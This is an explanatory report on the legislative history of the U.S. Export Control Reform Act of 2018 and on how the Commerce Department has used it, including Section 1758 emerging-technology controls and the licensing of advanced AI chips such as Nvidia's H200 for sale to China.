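# The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018

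## Why did the committee write a new export control law, and how did it pass?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the United States law under which the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. It began in the House Foreign Affairs Committee as H.R. 5040, a bill by the committee's Republican chairman, Ed Royce of California, and its senior Democrat, Eliot Engel of New York. Congress enacted it in August 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization act. Unlike the expired Cold War statute it replaced, ECRA has no expiry date.

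### Export controls and who runs them

An export control is a rule that forbids a person or company to send a particular thing abroad, or to a particular customer, without a government license. In *Modernizing Export Controls* (2018), the transcript of a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the bill, former Commerce Department official Kevin Wolf defined export controls more fully as the rules on moving technology, software, services and hardware to specific destinations, end users and end uses, for reasons of national security and foreign policy. They also cover re-export, which is shipment from one foreign country to another. Because the controls apply to knowledge as well, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it under the law.

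Dual-use items are goods, software and technology that have civilian uses as well as military, weapons-related, terrorism or law-enforcement uses. The State Department licenses exports of weapons, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use items and some less sensitive military items. BIS maintains the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List of items that need a license for some destinations.

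Most American exports do not require a license. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, found that about 97 percent of exports by value in 2019 were subject to the EAR. Items on the control list made up 13.7 percent of exports, and only 0.4 percent, worth $6.3 billion, required a license. That year BIS approved about 85 percent of the nearly 33,000 applications for tangible goods, denied about 1 percent, and returned the rest without action. The denial rate understates the effect of the rules because some exporters know which customers BIS is likely to refuse and never apply.

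The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that power to the president through export control laws. House rules assign export controls to the Foreign Affairs Committee. Engel said at the March hearing that overseeing dual-use exports was as important as the committee's work on arms exports. He explained that military research had usually preceded commercial products a few decades earlier, but commercial technology now often led to advanced weapons.

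### A statute that kept expiring

Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime system of export controls in 1949 and set an expiration date for it and for later versions. The last of these was the Export Administration Act of 1979, on which BIS based the EAR. From the late 1970s, Congress often let the authority expire before renewing it. Each time, the president kept the rules in force by declaring a national emergency and invoking an emergency statute, which from 1983 onward was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). According to Fergusson and colleagues, the EAR rested on IEEPA from 1994 until 2018, except while a renewal of the 1979 act was in effect from November 2000 to August 2001. Royce could therefore speak of a lapse of a quarter century, counting from 1994, and Engel of one of 17 years, counting from 2001.

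The controls had kept working in the meantime. Wolf, who had administered them, told the committee that IEEPA gave sufficient legal authority for the regulations and their enforcement, but he still wanted a permanent statute, partly so that Congress could express its will about a world very different from 1979. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who had worked on export controls for two decades, conceded that the arrangement had "worked, more or less", but objected that Congress had left the executive branch to run the policy. Engel pointed out that the government had processed some 34,000 licenses the year before under a temporary authority nearly two decades old.

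Royce also objected to the contents of the old law, which its drafters had designed for trade with the Soviet bloc and Congress had never comprehensively updated. Neither complaint was new in 2018. Members had introduced a series of replacement bills since 2001, all without success, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary on the new bill, *America First Moves to Export Controls* (2018).

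### H.R. 5040 in committee

Royce and Engel introduced H.R. 5040 on 15 February 2018. According to an article in the National Law Review, Royce justified the bill by pointing to Chinese government policies that forced American companies to hand over sensitive technology as a condition of doing business in China. The committee's summary, *H.R. 5040 -- Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, describes a bill with three titles. The first gave the president permanent authority over dual-use exports, repealed the 1979 act and kept the existing regulations in force. Its Section 109 also created a duty to identify emerging technologies that no control list yet covered. This duty grew into Section 1758 of the enacted law. The other two titles carried over older provisions against foreign boycotts and against the spread of missiles and of chemical and biological weapons.

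The committee held its hearing on 14 March 2018 with three witnesses, all former officials then working at law firms. Mario Mancuso had headed BIS as under secretary of commerce, Alan Larson had been under secretary of state for economic affairs, and Wolf had been assistant secretary of commerce for export administration. All three favored updating the export control system, so the discussion was more about how to design the bill than whether it was needed.

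On 17 April the committee met to amend the bill and vote on it, a step known as a markup. The 56-minute meeting also covered three other bills. According to the committee's transcript of the markup, *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018), Royce said the bill would close gaps that could let "cutting-edge technology like artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors" reach potential adversaries such as Beijing. He also stressed manufacturing know-how, including know-how passed on through joint ventures. Engel said the bill would bring the system up to date with how companies now develop and trade technology, and that it "reasserts the role of Congress". Ted Yoho, a Florida Republican, wanted biotechnology to be covered in future, and Royce promised to work on it. The committee approved all four bills together by voice vote.

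The package included an amendment by Sherman that changed what BIS must consider before granting a license. At the March hearing, Sherman had asked whether the Commerce Department ever refused an export because the technology would let a foreign competitor build a whole industry, even if the item posed no security threat. Wolf answered that this was not a factor in individual decisions. Sherman's amendment made it one by requiring the department to gather information on whether a major export would harm American production of items needed for national security.

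Sherman argued that the danger was just as real when the buyer was an ally. Once a factory's tools and methods had moved to Italy or Japan, the government there would decide which third countries could buy the factory's output, and it would not send Congress reports for approval. In March, Sherman had also raised the opposite risk, that blocking sales weakens American industry by sending buyers elsewhere and cutting the revenue that pays for the next generation of technology. Mancuso gave lower-grade semiconductors as an example of a product where selling widely helps, because manufacturers need economies of scale.

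The amendment survives in Section 1756(d) of ECRA, in a form stronger than the one Sherman described to the committee. BIS must assess the effect of a proposed export on the defense industrial base, and must deny the license if the effect would be significantly negative. The section counts three kinds of harm:

- less availability of an American-made item that the Defense Department or another agency is likely to buy for national security, or that goes into producing one;
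- less American production of an item that came out of federally funded national security research;
- fewer jobs for people whose skills are necessary to keep making such items.

Applicants have to supply the information for the assessment, including whether the export would allow significant production of defense-related items abroad.

### The bargain with FIRRMA

While the Foreign Affairs Committee worked on exports, the Financial Services Committee worked on foreign investment. Its bill, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), reformed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. Mancuso explained that under existing law, CFIUS could act only if the investor was foreign, the target was an American business and the deal gave the investor control.

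A Chinese company could obtain technology without meeting those conditions, for instance by forming a joint venture abroad to which an American partner contributed designs and expertise. FIRRMA as first introduced would have let CFIUS review some of these transfers. By late June both chambers had removed that language, according to *House Passes CFIUS Reform Bill* (2018), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

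In March, Wolf had described two options. Congress could give the government a broad power to examine large numbers of transactions and decide afterwards which were dangerous. Or the government could identify the important technologies in advance, list them, and require a license to transfer them to the destinations and users of concern. Wolf preferred the second option because companies would know the rules in advance and it would burden harmless investment less. Larson thought that the agencies with expertise in technology transfers should lead on them, and that CFIUS should keep to acquisitions.

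Another reason was legal, since a license requirement applies to the technology itself, regardless of the contract under which it goes abroad. According to the Congressional Record's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), the House text required the president to impose controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction" and listed joint ventures among its examples. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who helped write the House FIRRMA, told the House that the revised bill would use a stronger export control process for joint ventures and avoid duplicating agency work, as earlier drafts would have. The revised bill also left outbound transfers with the Foreign Affairs Committee, which already had jurisdiction over export controls.

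Supporters of the arrangement recognized that it could miss a worrying deal involving a technology that nobody had thought to list. A CFIUS review might have stopped such a deal, but a list-based licensing system cannot unless officials add the technology in time or restrict the particular recipient. Wolf said success would take new resources and "a lot of very clever thinking" about technologies outside the traditional system. Mancuso agreed that the legal authority was broad enough, but doubted that BIS had the resources or the practice to police transfers inside the United States. Robert Pittenger, the North Carolina Republican who sponsored FIRRMA in the House, supported the final House version but noted that both chambers had departed from the original concept.

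### From H.R. 5040 to the defense bill

H.R. 5040 did not advance past the April markup, and LegiScan's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018), a legislative tracking page, lists it as having died in the chamber. Its text became the eighth title, "Export Control Reform", of H.R. 5841, the House version of FIRRMA. On 26 June Royce asked the House to pass the combined bill, and in closing the debate he thanked colleagues for incorporating "the text that I authored as H.R. 5040". The House passed it by 400 votes to 2, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record.

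The Senate had instead included its version of FIRRMA as Title XVII of its defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2019, H.R. 5515, which it passed on 18 June, as the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA)* records. Negotiators from the two chambers therefore had to settle the investment reforms in the conference on the defense bill, and the House's export control title entered those talks along with its version of FIRRMA. The final text of ECRA appeared in the conference report on 23 July. The defense bill gave the committee's title a good chance of becoming law. Covington's *Export Control Reform Act Is Finalized in Congress* (2018), a law firm's note written a week after the conference report, called the bill "must-pass" legislation and expected a signature within two weeks.

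The House took up and passed the conference report on 26 July, under a resolution printed in the Congressional Record as *Providing for Consideration of Conference Report on H.R. 5515* (2018). The Senate passed the report on 1 August, and President Trump signed the bill on 13 August 2018, just under six months after Royce and Engel had introduced their own bill. ECRA became sections 1741 to 1781 of Public Law 115-232.

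The committee lost some of the provisions it had written, including one on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, the countries whose governments the secretary of state has found to have repeatedly supported international terrorism. Because listing a country brings export license requirements, the procedure for removing one was part of the export control statute. Under the existing procedure, a president could remove a country whose government had not changed by certifying that it had not supported terrorism for six months. Congress then had 45 days to block the removal, which it could do only by passing a joint resolution that the president could veto.

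The committee's bill lengthened the required clean record to 24 months and the review period to 90 days. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, a Florida Republican and former chair of the committee, thought even this was too little. She said at the markup that Congress would still need a veto-proof majority to stop a removal, and that it had been powerless when earlier administrations took North Korea and Cuba off the list. Royce replied that the longer periods would give better evidence that a government had abandoned terrorism and more time to reject a removal.

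The bill that the House passed on 26 June still had both longer periods in Section 814(c), but the corresponding part of the enacted law, Section 1754(c), has 45 days and six months. The negotiators had restored the old numbers, and Ros-Lehtinen's objection about the veto applied more strongly to the final law than to the bill. Royce welcomed the House vote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Royce Statement on NDAA Passage* but did not mention the change.

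### Old practice and a new target

Some observers at the time saw the act mainly as codification. FreightWaves' *Lawmakers push bill to codify export control reform*, a trade press report on the March hearing, described a bill to "re-codify" controls that the Commerce Department already administered. Covington likewise began with the permanent statutory basis for existing controls, then turned to the new process for emerging and foundational technologies. The act's text supports this reading for most of the system. It kept the EAR in force, let pending license applications continue, and gave a statutory basis to both the control list and the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties.

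Codification was incomplete, and some omissions fit poorly with Engel's promise to restore the role of Congress. The 1979 act had required the executive to renew foreign policy controls every year, report to Congress on their purpose and send the secretary of commerce to testify about them. Fergusson and colleagues point out that ECRA has no such cycle. It also does not repeat the old requirement of licenses for crime-control equipment. That requirement remains in the EAR, but the executive could now change it without new legislation. At the March hearing, Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, had asked how American companies could be selling DNA sequencers and surveillance equipment to Chinese authorities who were detaining Uyghurs on a mass scale.

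The law firm Crowell & Moring took the other view, writing that despite its title, the bill did little to advance the goals of the Obama administration's Export Control Reform initiative, which had sought a single licensing agency and a single control list. To the firm, the bill seemed aimed mainly at keeping emerging technologies from American adversaries, above all China. The new provisions fit that reading. Besides the mandate on emerging technologies, ECRA required a review of license requirements for countries under a comprehensive American arms embargo, a group that includes China. Royce spoke of China at the bill's introduction, the hearing and the markup. After the House approved the final text, he named China and Russia as the countries that had exploited the gaps in the old controls.

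## What does Section 1758 require, and what has it produced?

Section 1758 requires the government to identify technologies that are essential to national security but missing from the main control lists, and to control their export. By BIS's count, the section has produced 47 controls. Of these, 46 matched agreements with other countries, and the one the United States imposed alone has expired.

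### What the section orders

Section 1758 requires the president to establish and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments take part, with other agencies as needed. A technology must be essential to national security and must not already fall within the main categories of "critical technologies" in the CFIUS statute. As BIS explained in *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), the candidates are therefore items that need a license only for a few narrow reasons, such as anti-terrorism or crime control, and items in a residual class called EAR99, which the Commerce Control List does not name.

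The agencies must draw on public information, classified intelligence, what CFIUS has learned from its reviews, and the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. They must also take three things into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- how a control would affect its development in the United States;
- how well a control would limit its spread to foreign countries.

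The process must include a public comment period. Kevin Wolf, who had testified on the committee's bill in 2018, returned to Section 1758 in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021). He concluded from the three factors that a technology widely available abroad is a poor candidate for a unilateral U.S. control.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the secretary of commerce "shall establish appropriate controls". The secretary chooses how strict they are, but must at least require a license for exports to countries under an American embargo. This includes countries under an arms embargo, such as China. The secretary can also impose interim controls, for instance by notifying a company that it needs a license. If a joint venture applies for a license, the department may ask who holds a significant stake in the foreign partner.

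The secretary may not control anything that the emergency statute IEEPA exempts, such as personal communications. The secretary also need not require a license for several kinds of ordinary business:

- selling a finished product with the know-how that the company generally supplies to its customers;
- selling a product with the integration services that the company generally offers;
- supplying equipment, and instructions for operating it, that the foreign buyer could not use to produce critical technologies;
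- buying from a foreign manufacturer that gains no other right to use the American technology;
- contributing to industry standards.

The secretary of state must then propose each identified technology to the relevant multilateral export control regime. The four regimes are groups of states that agree on common control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items, the Australia Group covers items related to chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover missiles and nuclear items. If a regime has not added the technology within three years of the proposal, the responsible American agency may decide whether to keep the control. Every 180 days, the Commerce Department must report on its actions to CFIUS and eight congressional committees, including House Foreign Affairs.

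Section 109 of the committee's original bill, the U.S. Congress's *HR 5040* (2018), covered only "emerging critical technologies", as did the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary. Its test was looser than the enacted law's, since it reached any unlisted technology that "could be essential" for keeping or gaining a technological advantage over countries that threaten the United States. The enacted law added foundational technologies, dropped the comparison with rivals and required that the technology be essential. It also omitted the bill's one-year deadline for taking a technology to the multilateral regimes.

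ECRA does not define "emerging" or "foundational", or say what "national security" means in Section 1758. Wolf thought Congress deliberately left "national security" undefined so that successive administrations could decide what it meant as threats changed.

### The link to foreign investment

The CFIUS statute separately classifies every technology identified under Section 1758 as a critical technology. Foreign investors must notify CFIUS of certain deals involving critical technologies, even when they gain no control of the American company. Wolf said Congress wanted the identification process to produce more of these mandatory filings, as well as more export controls. In October 2020, the Treasury Department strengthened this connection by tying mandatory filings to the export control lists instead of a list of 27 industries.

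### Two calls for comment and a change of terms

BIS began with a request for public comment, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which it published on 19 November 2018. The notice named 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, quantum technology, robotics and hypersonics, and asked which specific technologies within them deserved control. The artificial intelligence category had eleven examples:

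- deep learning and other uses of neural networks;
- genetic algorithms and similar evolutionary methods;
- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards;
- image recognition and other kinds of computer vision;
- expert systems that support decisions or teaching;
- recognition and production of speech;
- machine translation and other language processing;
- scheduling, game playing and other planning;
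- manipulated audio and video, such as cloned voices and deepfakes;
- cloud technologies for AI;
- chipsets for AI.

Chips also appeared elsewhere in the notice. The microprocessor category included systems-on-chip and memory stacked on a chip, and the advanced computing category included memory-centric logic. BIS asked how to define emerging technology, how developed each technology was in the United States and abroad, and how controls would affect American leadership. It first allowed 30 days for comments, then extended the period in December. In *Unfinished Business* (2021), Emma Rafaelof, a policy analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted 246 responses.

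BIS followed with a call for comments on foundational technologies on 27 August 2020, two years after ECRA became law. It described them as technologies that may warrant stricter controls because a present or potential use threatens national security. Its examples, which included chipmaking equipment and its software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, came from items that already needed a license for export to military customers in some countries. BIS asked the public how to define the term and choose the items, but proposed no specific controls.

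In May 2022 BIS stopped distinguishing between emerging and foundational technologies. Its proposed rule on four marine toxins, *Commerce Control List* (2022), said that BIS would call every technology it identified a "Section 1758 technology". The toxins occur in nature, so they might count as foundational, but new methods of synthesizing and purifying them might count as emerging. A technology could also be in production at one company while others were still developing it. BIS admitted that sorting technologies into the two categories had sometimes delayed controls, and said that ECRA did not require it. An alert on JD Supra (2022), a site that carries law firms' commentary, noted that the change followed industry complaints about unclear guidance on what qualified.

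### The 47 controls

BIS keeps a numbered list on its web page *Emerging Technology Division*. In early December 2026 the list had these entries:

| Date of rule | Number | Regime | What BIS controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2019 | 5 | Wassenaar Arrangement | Microwave transistors, post-quantum cryptography, software for recovery from electromagnetic pulses, underwater acoustic systems, air-launch platforms for spacecraft |
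| 6 January 2020 | 1 | None | AI software for analyzing geospatial imagery (expired January 2023) |
| 17 June 2020 | 25 | Australia Group | 24 precursor chemicals, single-use cultivation chambers |
| 5 October 2020 | 6 | Wassenaar Arrangement | Hybrid machine tools, software for extreme ultraviolet lithography, wafer-finishing technology, tools for extracting data from locked devices, police monitoring software, sub-orbital craft |
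| 5 October 2021 | 1 | Australia Group | Software for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers |
| 15 August 2022 | 4 | Wassenaar Arrangement | Two semiconductor materials, chip design software, combustion technology |
| 17 January 2023 | 4 | Australia Group | Four marine toxins |
| 23 December 2024 | 1 | Australia Group | Automated peptide synthesizers |

The list has no entries from 2025 or 2026. More than half of the total is the 24 precursor chemicals, which BIS added in a single rule but counts individually. BIS starts its count with five Wassenaar controls from May 2019, whereas Rafaelof took the chemical and biological items of June 2020 to be the first set of emerging technologies.

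The only control aimed specifically at AI applied to software for training a deep neural network to analyze satellite images and similar data automatically. BIS imposed it in January 2020 as a temporary measure and renewed it twice while the government sought agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members did not reach consensus, and the control lapsed in January 2023.

The August 2022 rule shows the more common route, in which BIS implements controls already agreed with other countries. In December 2021 the 42 Wassenaar states had agreed to control a set of items that included four technologies. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine* (2022) describes them. Two are gallium oxide and diamond substrates, base materials for semiconductors that can withstand higher voltages and temperatures. The third is pressure gain combustion,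 which has possible uses in rockets and hypersonic systems. The fourth, which BIS classified as 3D006, is software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors.

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel the current flows through. BIS said the design was key to making chips at the 3-nanometer generation and below, and that such chips could be faster, more energy-efficient and more resistant to radiation, which is useful in military satellites. The entry covers only software specially designed for developing chips with these transistors, not the finished chips.

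BIS issued the controls in an interim final rule, *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). The rule took effect on 15 August, the day it was published, and BIS invited public comments afterwards. Under Section 1758, the United States identifies a technology, controls it and then proposes the control to its allies. In this case the allies had agreed to the controls eight months before the American rule. Their earlier agreement reduced the risk that foreign competitors would take the sales that American exporters lost, but it left the public little chance to influence the terms.

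The marine toxins and peptide synthesizers went through public comment first. BIS proposed unilateral controls on the toxins in May 2022, but the Australia Group had also adopted them by the time BIS issued the final rule, *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023).

Peptide synthesizers build short chains of amino acids, some of which are toxins. In BIS's *Commerce Furthers Work to Identify Emerging Technologies with National Security Implications* (2022), a senior official argued that advances in the machines were making it easier to produce toxins the government already controlled. The National Law Review reported that the request for comments drew five responses. One commenter objected that making toxins this way was not viable, except for conotoxins, which come from cone snails.

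*Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, by Tara Gonzalez and Kate Koren, who head two BIS technology divisions, describes how the agencies assess such a case. A steering committee led by BIS, with the Defense, Energy and State Departments as core members, examines a technology's maturity, military uses, commercial market and foreign suppliers, and whether a control would be workable. For peptide synthesizers, the committee found manufacturers in Britain and Sweden, which made allied cooperation essential. The final rule came 27 months after the request for comments. It covers machines that are at least partly automated and can make one millimole or more of a peptide, which excludes the smallest equipment.

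### The dispute over BIS's pace

In a June 2021 staff paper, which the commission had not necessarily endorsed, Rafaelof concluded that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Her main complaint was that almost three years after ECRA, BIS had finished neither its list of emerging technologies nor its list of foundational ones. Meanwhile, companies could export technologies that BIS might later restrict, and investors could not tell which deals would need a filing.

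She also argued that the delay weakened CFIUS. American AI startups had attracted just over $17 billion in foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, and clear definitions of the AI technologies of concern would probably have made CFIUS filings mandatory for some of those deals. She suggested that Congress consider an investigation by the Commerce Department's inspector general and ask whether Commerce was the right department to run export controls.

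Jeremy Pelter, the acting head of BIS, replied to the commission that September (*Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter*, 2021). He said BIS would not create a separate list because it would add each technology to the existing Commerce Control List. By then, BIS had controlled 37 emerging technologies, 36 of them with allies. Wolf read the law the same way as Pelter. The text supports their reading, since it orders the government to identify and control technologies but does not mention a separate list. Wolf did suggest that BIS collect the Section 1758 controls on a web page, which it now does.

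Pelter also defended the preference for working with allies. Like Sherman in 2018, he warned that blocking American sales can send buyers to foreign suppliers. His example was satellites, which the United States began treating as military goods in 1999 while other countries kept them under looser dual-use rules. The American share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996-1998 to 41 percent in 2002-2005. These figures do not show how much of the fall the American rules caused, but companies blamed them for an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales in 2003-2006. Export Compliance Daily (2021), a trade publication, reported that Pelter took the criticism "to heart" but would not abandon the multilateral approach to move faster.

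His count of 37 did not answer all of Rafaelof's criticism. She had observed that the June 2020 controls came out of multilateral talks and did not seem to relate to any of the 14 categories. Wolf cited ECRA's statement of policy, under which the work on new technologies should be in addition to the traditional updating of multilateral lists. Pelter himself described the work as a continuation of what BIS had done with the regimes before 2018. The controls also added little to CFIUS's reach. BIS imposed all 46 multilateral controls for reasons of national security or chemical and biological weapons, and as BIS describes the CFIUS statute, items controlled for those reasons are critical technologies whether or not they are identified under Section 1758.

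BIS had produced less on foundational technologies. Pelter said the bureau had reviewed about 80 comments (Rafaelof had counted 54) and was preparing proposals for the regimes. He also said that many of these technologies were already in production abroad, and that a 2020 rule restricting sales to Chinese military users served the same purpose.

Wolf said he did not know why BIS had taken two years even to ask for comments on foundational technologies. He was concerned that the government had probably still not defined what the new controls were for. When governments want to control missiles, engineers can identify the parts and know-how a missile needs. But artificial intelligence is largely know-how that is spread worldwide and uses widely available items, so officials must decide what harm they want to prevent before they can choose what to restrict. Without that decision, he argued, no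 one could judge whether BIS was moving too slowly or too fast.

He also doubted that the existing regimes could do the job. Their mandates concern weapons and closely related items, not competition with China, and the Wassenaar Arrangement can act only with the consent of every member, including Russia. He recommended working through smaller groups of allies that produce a given technology, and giving the export control agencies more money and staff. He asked Congress to be patient, because announcing plans too early could drive the affected industries out of the United States.

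BIS has added ten controls since that hearing. None of them covers AI chipsets, which its 2018 notice listed as a candidate. BIS instead restricts advanced AI chips under the act's general authorities.

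## Which parts of the act support the controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment?

Sections 1753 and 1754, ECRA's general authorities, support the controls. They let the government list items, require licenses and restrict particular customers and uses. BIS's list of Section 1758 controls includes none of the rules on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment that the bureau has issued since October 2022.

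### The authority that BIS cites

BIS began the current controls on 7 October 2022 with an interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule added entries to the Commerce Control List, including 3A090 for high-performance chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, 4D090 for software associated with those computers, and 3B090 for certain chipmaking equipment. Sales to China now required a license, and BIS would presume denial for most applications. But it would consider applications case by case for chipmaking items going to factories in China whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or an allied country.

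BIS cited ECRA as a whole as its authority for the rule. In the part on chipmaking equipment, it said it would not use Section 1758, which requires a comment period, because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

Later rules extended these controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) applied the chip license requirement to most countries that are of national security concern, of missile concern, or under an American arms embargo. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered chipmaking equipment. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended BIS's controls to more items made abroad. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) added checks for foundries, which make chips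 to other companies' designs, and for companies that package and test chips.

BIS was more specific about its authority in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed its policy on some sales to China. It cited Section 1753, all sixteen powers in Section 1754(a), and Section 1762(a), which exempts BIS from the usual rulemaking procedure. It did not cite Section 1758 in that explanation.

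### Foreign-made chips and individual companies

Section 1753, titled *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, requires the president to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". An in-country transfer is a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country. The section applies to foreign persons as well as Americans, which matters because factories in Taiwan make many of the chips at issue.

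BIS controls those chips through foreign direct product rules. These rules apply the EAR to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software and is going to a specified destination or user. The October 2022 rule created two of them, for advanced computing and supercomputers, and expanded a third for 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List. A year later, BIS extended the advanced computing rule to buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

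ECRA's definitions, in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, do not specify when a foreign-made item comes under American jurisdiction. *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, argues that the broad rules aimed at listed companies may exceed the act's authority and probably violate international law or soon will. It objects that many of the companies have substantial commercial business and that the United States has agreed to limit the rules in exchange for economic concessions.

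Section 1753 answers only part of this objection. It plainly covers foreign sellers, but only when the item is already under American jurisdiction. The act's statement of policy gives BIS more support, because it allows controls that significantly further foreign policy as well as controls on items with military potential.

Section 1754(a) lets the secretary of commerce apply these controls by maintaining lists of items, foreign persons and end uses, and by conditioning, suspending or revoking licenses. The secretary can also notify a single company that it needs a license, without first publishing a rule. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it had received such a notice for its A100 and H100 chips, about six weeks before BIS published its general controls. It disclosed another, for the H20, in April 2025.

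### Americans who work with Chinese chip factories

Section 1753(a)(2) covers the activities of American citizens, residents and companies anywhere in the world, even when the items they handle fall outside the EAR. In October 2022 it was limited to activities relating to six subjects:

- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles;
- chemical or biological weapons;
- whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors;
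- foreign maritime nuclear projects;
- foreign military intelligence services.

Section 1754(d) requires a license for supporting the first five, for example through design, maintenance or repair.

BIS used this power to require a license from Americans who ship, help ship or service items for advanced chip production in China. It argued that advanced chips help model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military industry, makes it hard for an engineer to know what a factory's chips are for. BIS therefore required a license even when the American could not determine the chips' end use.

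Chip factories, however, are not on the statutory list. Section 1754(e) lets the secretary notify Americans that they need a license if an activity "involves the types of movement, service, or support" that Section 1754(d) describes. BIS applied the requirement to work that "could involve" such support. The words "types of" give BIS some room for interpretation, but Section 1753(a)(2) refers to activities relating to "specific" weapons, which suggests that the work must be tied to weapons more closely than by the general usefulness of fast chips.

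In December 2022, Congress changed the last item on the list to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". This gives BIS a better basis for restricting work that helps the Chinese armed forces, though the new wording still does not mention chip factories. BIS's October 2023 rule limited the requirement to Americans who authorize shipments, make deliveries or service equipment, and excluded clerical work, published information and fundamental research. The same rule extended the control from China and Macau to all arms-embargoed countries.

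### Rulemaking without notice or ordinary court review

With narrow exceptions, Section 1762(a) exempts BIS's work under the act's main part from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make rules. BIS can therefore issue a rule without first proposing it and considering comments. Companies also lose the usual way to challenge a rule in court as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers.

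In October 2022, BIS also claimed a second exemption, which the Administrative Procedure Act gives to military and foreign affairs functions. That exemption would have been enough to avoid advance notice and comment, but it does not remove judicial review. BIS has often asked for comments after a rule takes effect, as it did for the October 2022 controls, but the January 2026 change was a final rule.

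The exemption in Section 1762(a) explains only part of BIS's choice to use the general authorities, because it also covers Section 1758. But Section 1758 has its own comment requirement, which the general authorities lack. BIS cited urgency, which is a less convincing reason because Section 1758 allows interim controls, including notices to individual companies. Less than two months earlier, BIS had used an interim final rule for the Section 1758 control on gate-all-around software and taken comments afterwards. But allies had already agreed to that control, while the October rule was unilateral and much broader.

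The general authorities also let BIS avoid the interagency process for identifying a technology as essential to national security, and the State Department did not have to propose the controls to a multilateral regime. BIS did promise to replace its unilateral controls if a regime adopted multilateral ones. Using the general authorities had little effect on the screening of foreign investment, because BIS controlled the chips and equipment for reasons of "regional stability", and the CFIUS statute counts items controlled for that reason as critical technologies.

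ECRA still sets some limits on the general authorities. Under its statement of policy, the government must keep evaluating how controls affect American technological leadership, and should use unilateral controls only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. But Section 1762(a) makes it hard for a company to enforce those limits in court.

### An H200 license, step by step

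Nvidia's H200 chip is on the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains under Section 1754(a)(1), and selling it to a company in China requires a license under Section 1754(a)(5). Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications for such sales with a presumption of denial. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

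The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and Nvidia must supply evidence and certifications on several points:

- The sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.
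- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test samples from the shipment there before export.

Nvidia must also list remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is there. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license if the chips would go directly from Taiwan to China, or to a Chinese company's data center in a third country.

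BIS then reviews the application with other agencies. Section 1756 provides for "appropriate" agencies to take part, and Section 1755 lists the Defense, State and Energy Departments among those on which the president relies. Congress stated that the review should generally take no more than 30 days, but did not make this limit binding.

BIS must also apply the industrial-base test that grew out of Sherman's amendment, but the test fits the H200 poorly. All three kinds of harm it covers concern items produced in the United States or the workers who make them, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. A shortage of imported H200s at the Defense Department might therefore not count as harm. The supply certifications in the January rule cover this gap because they protect all American customers wherever the chips were made, but BIS can change that rule without Congress.

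### The government's 25 percent share

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25 percent. Section 1756(c) prohibits fees "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for an export license. The administration therefore collects the money through an import tariff, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

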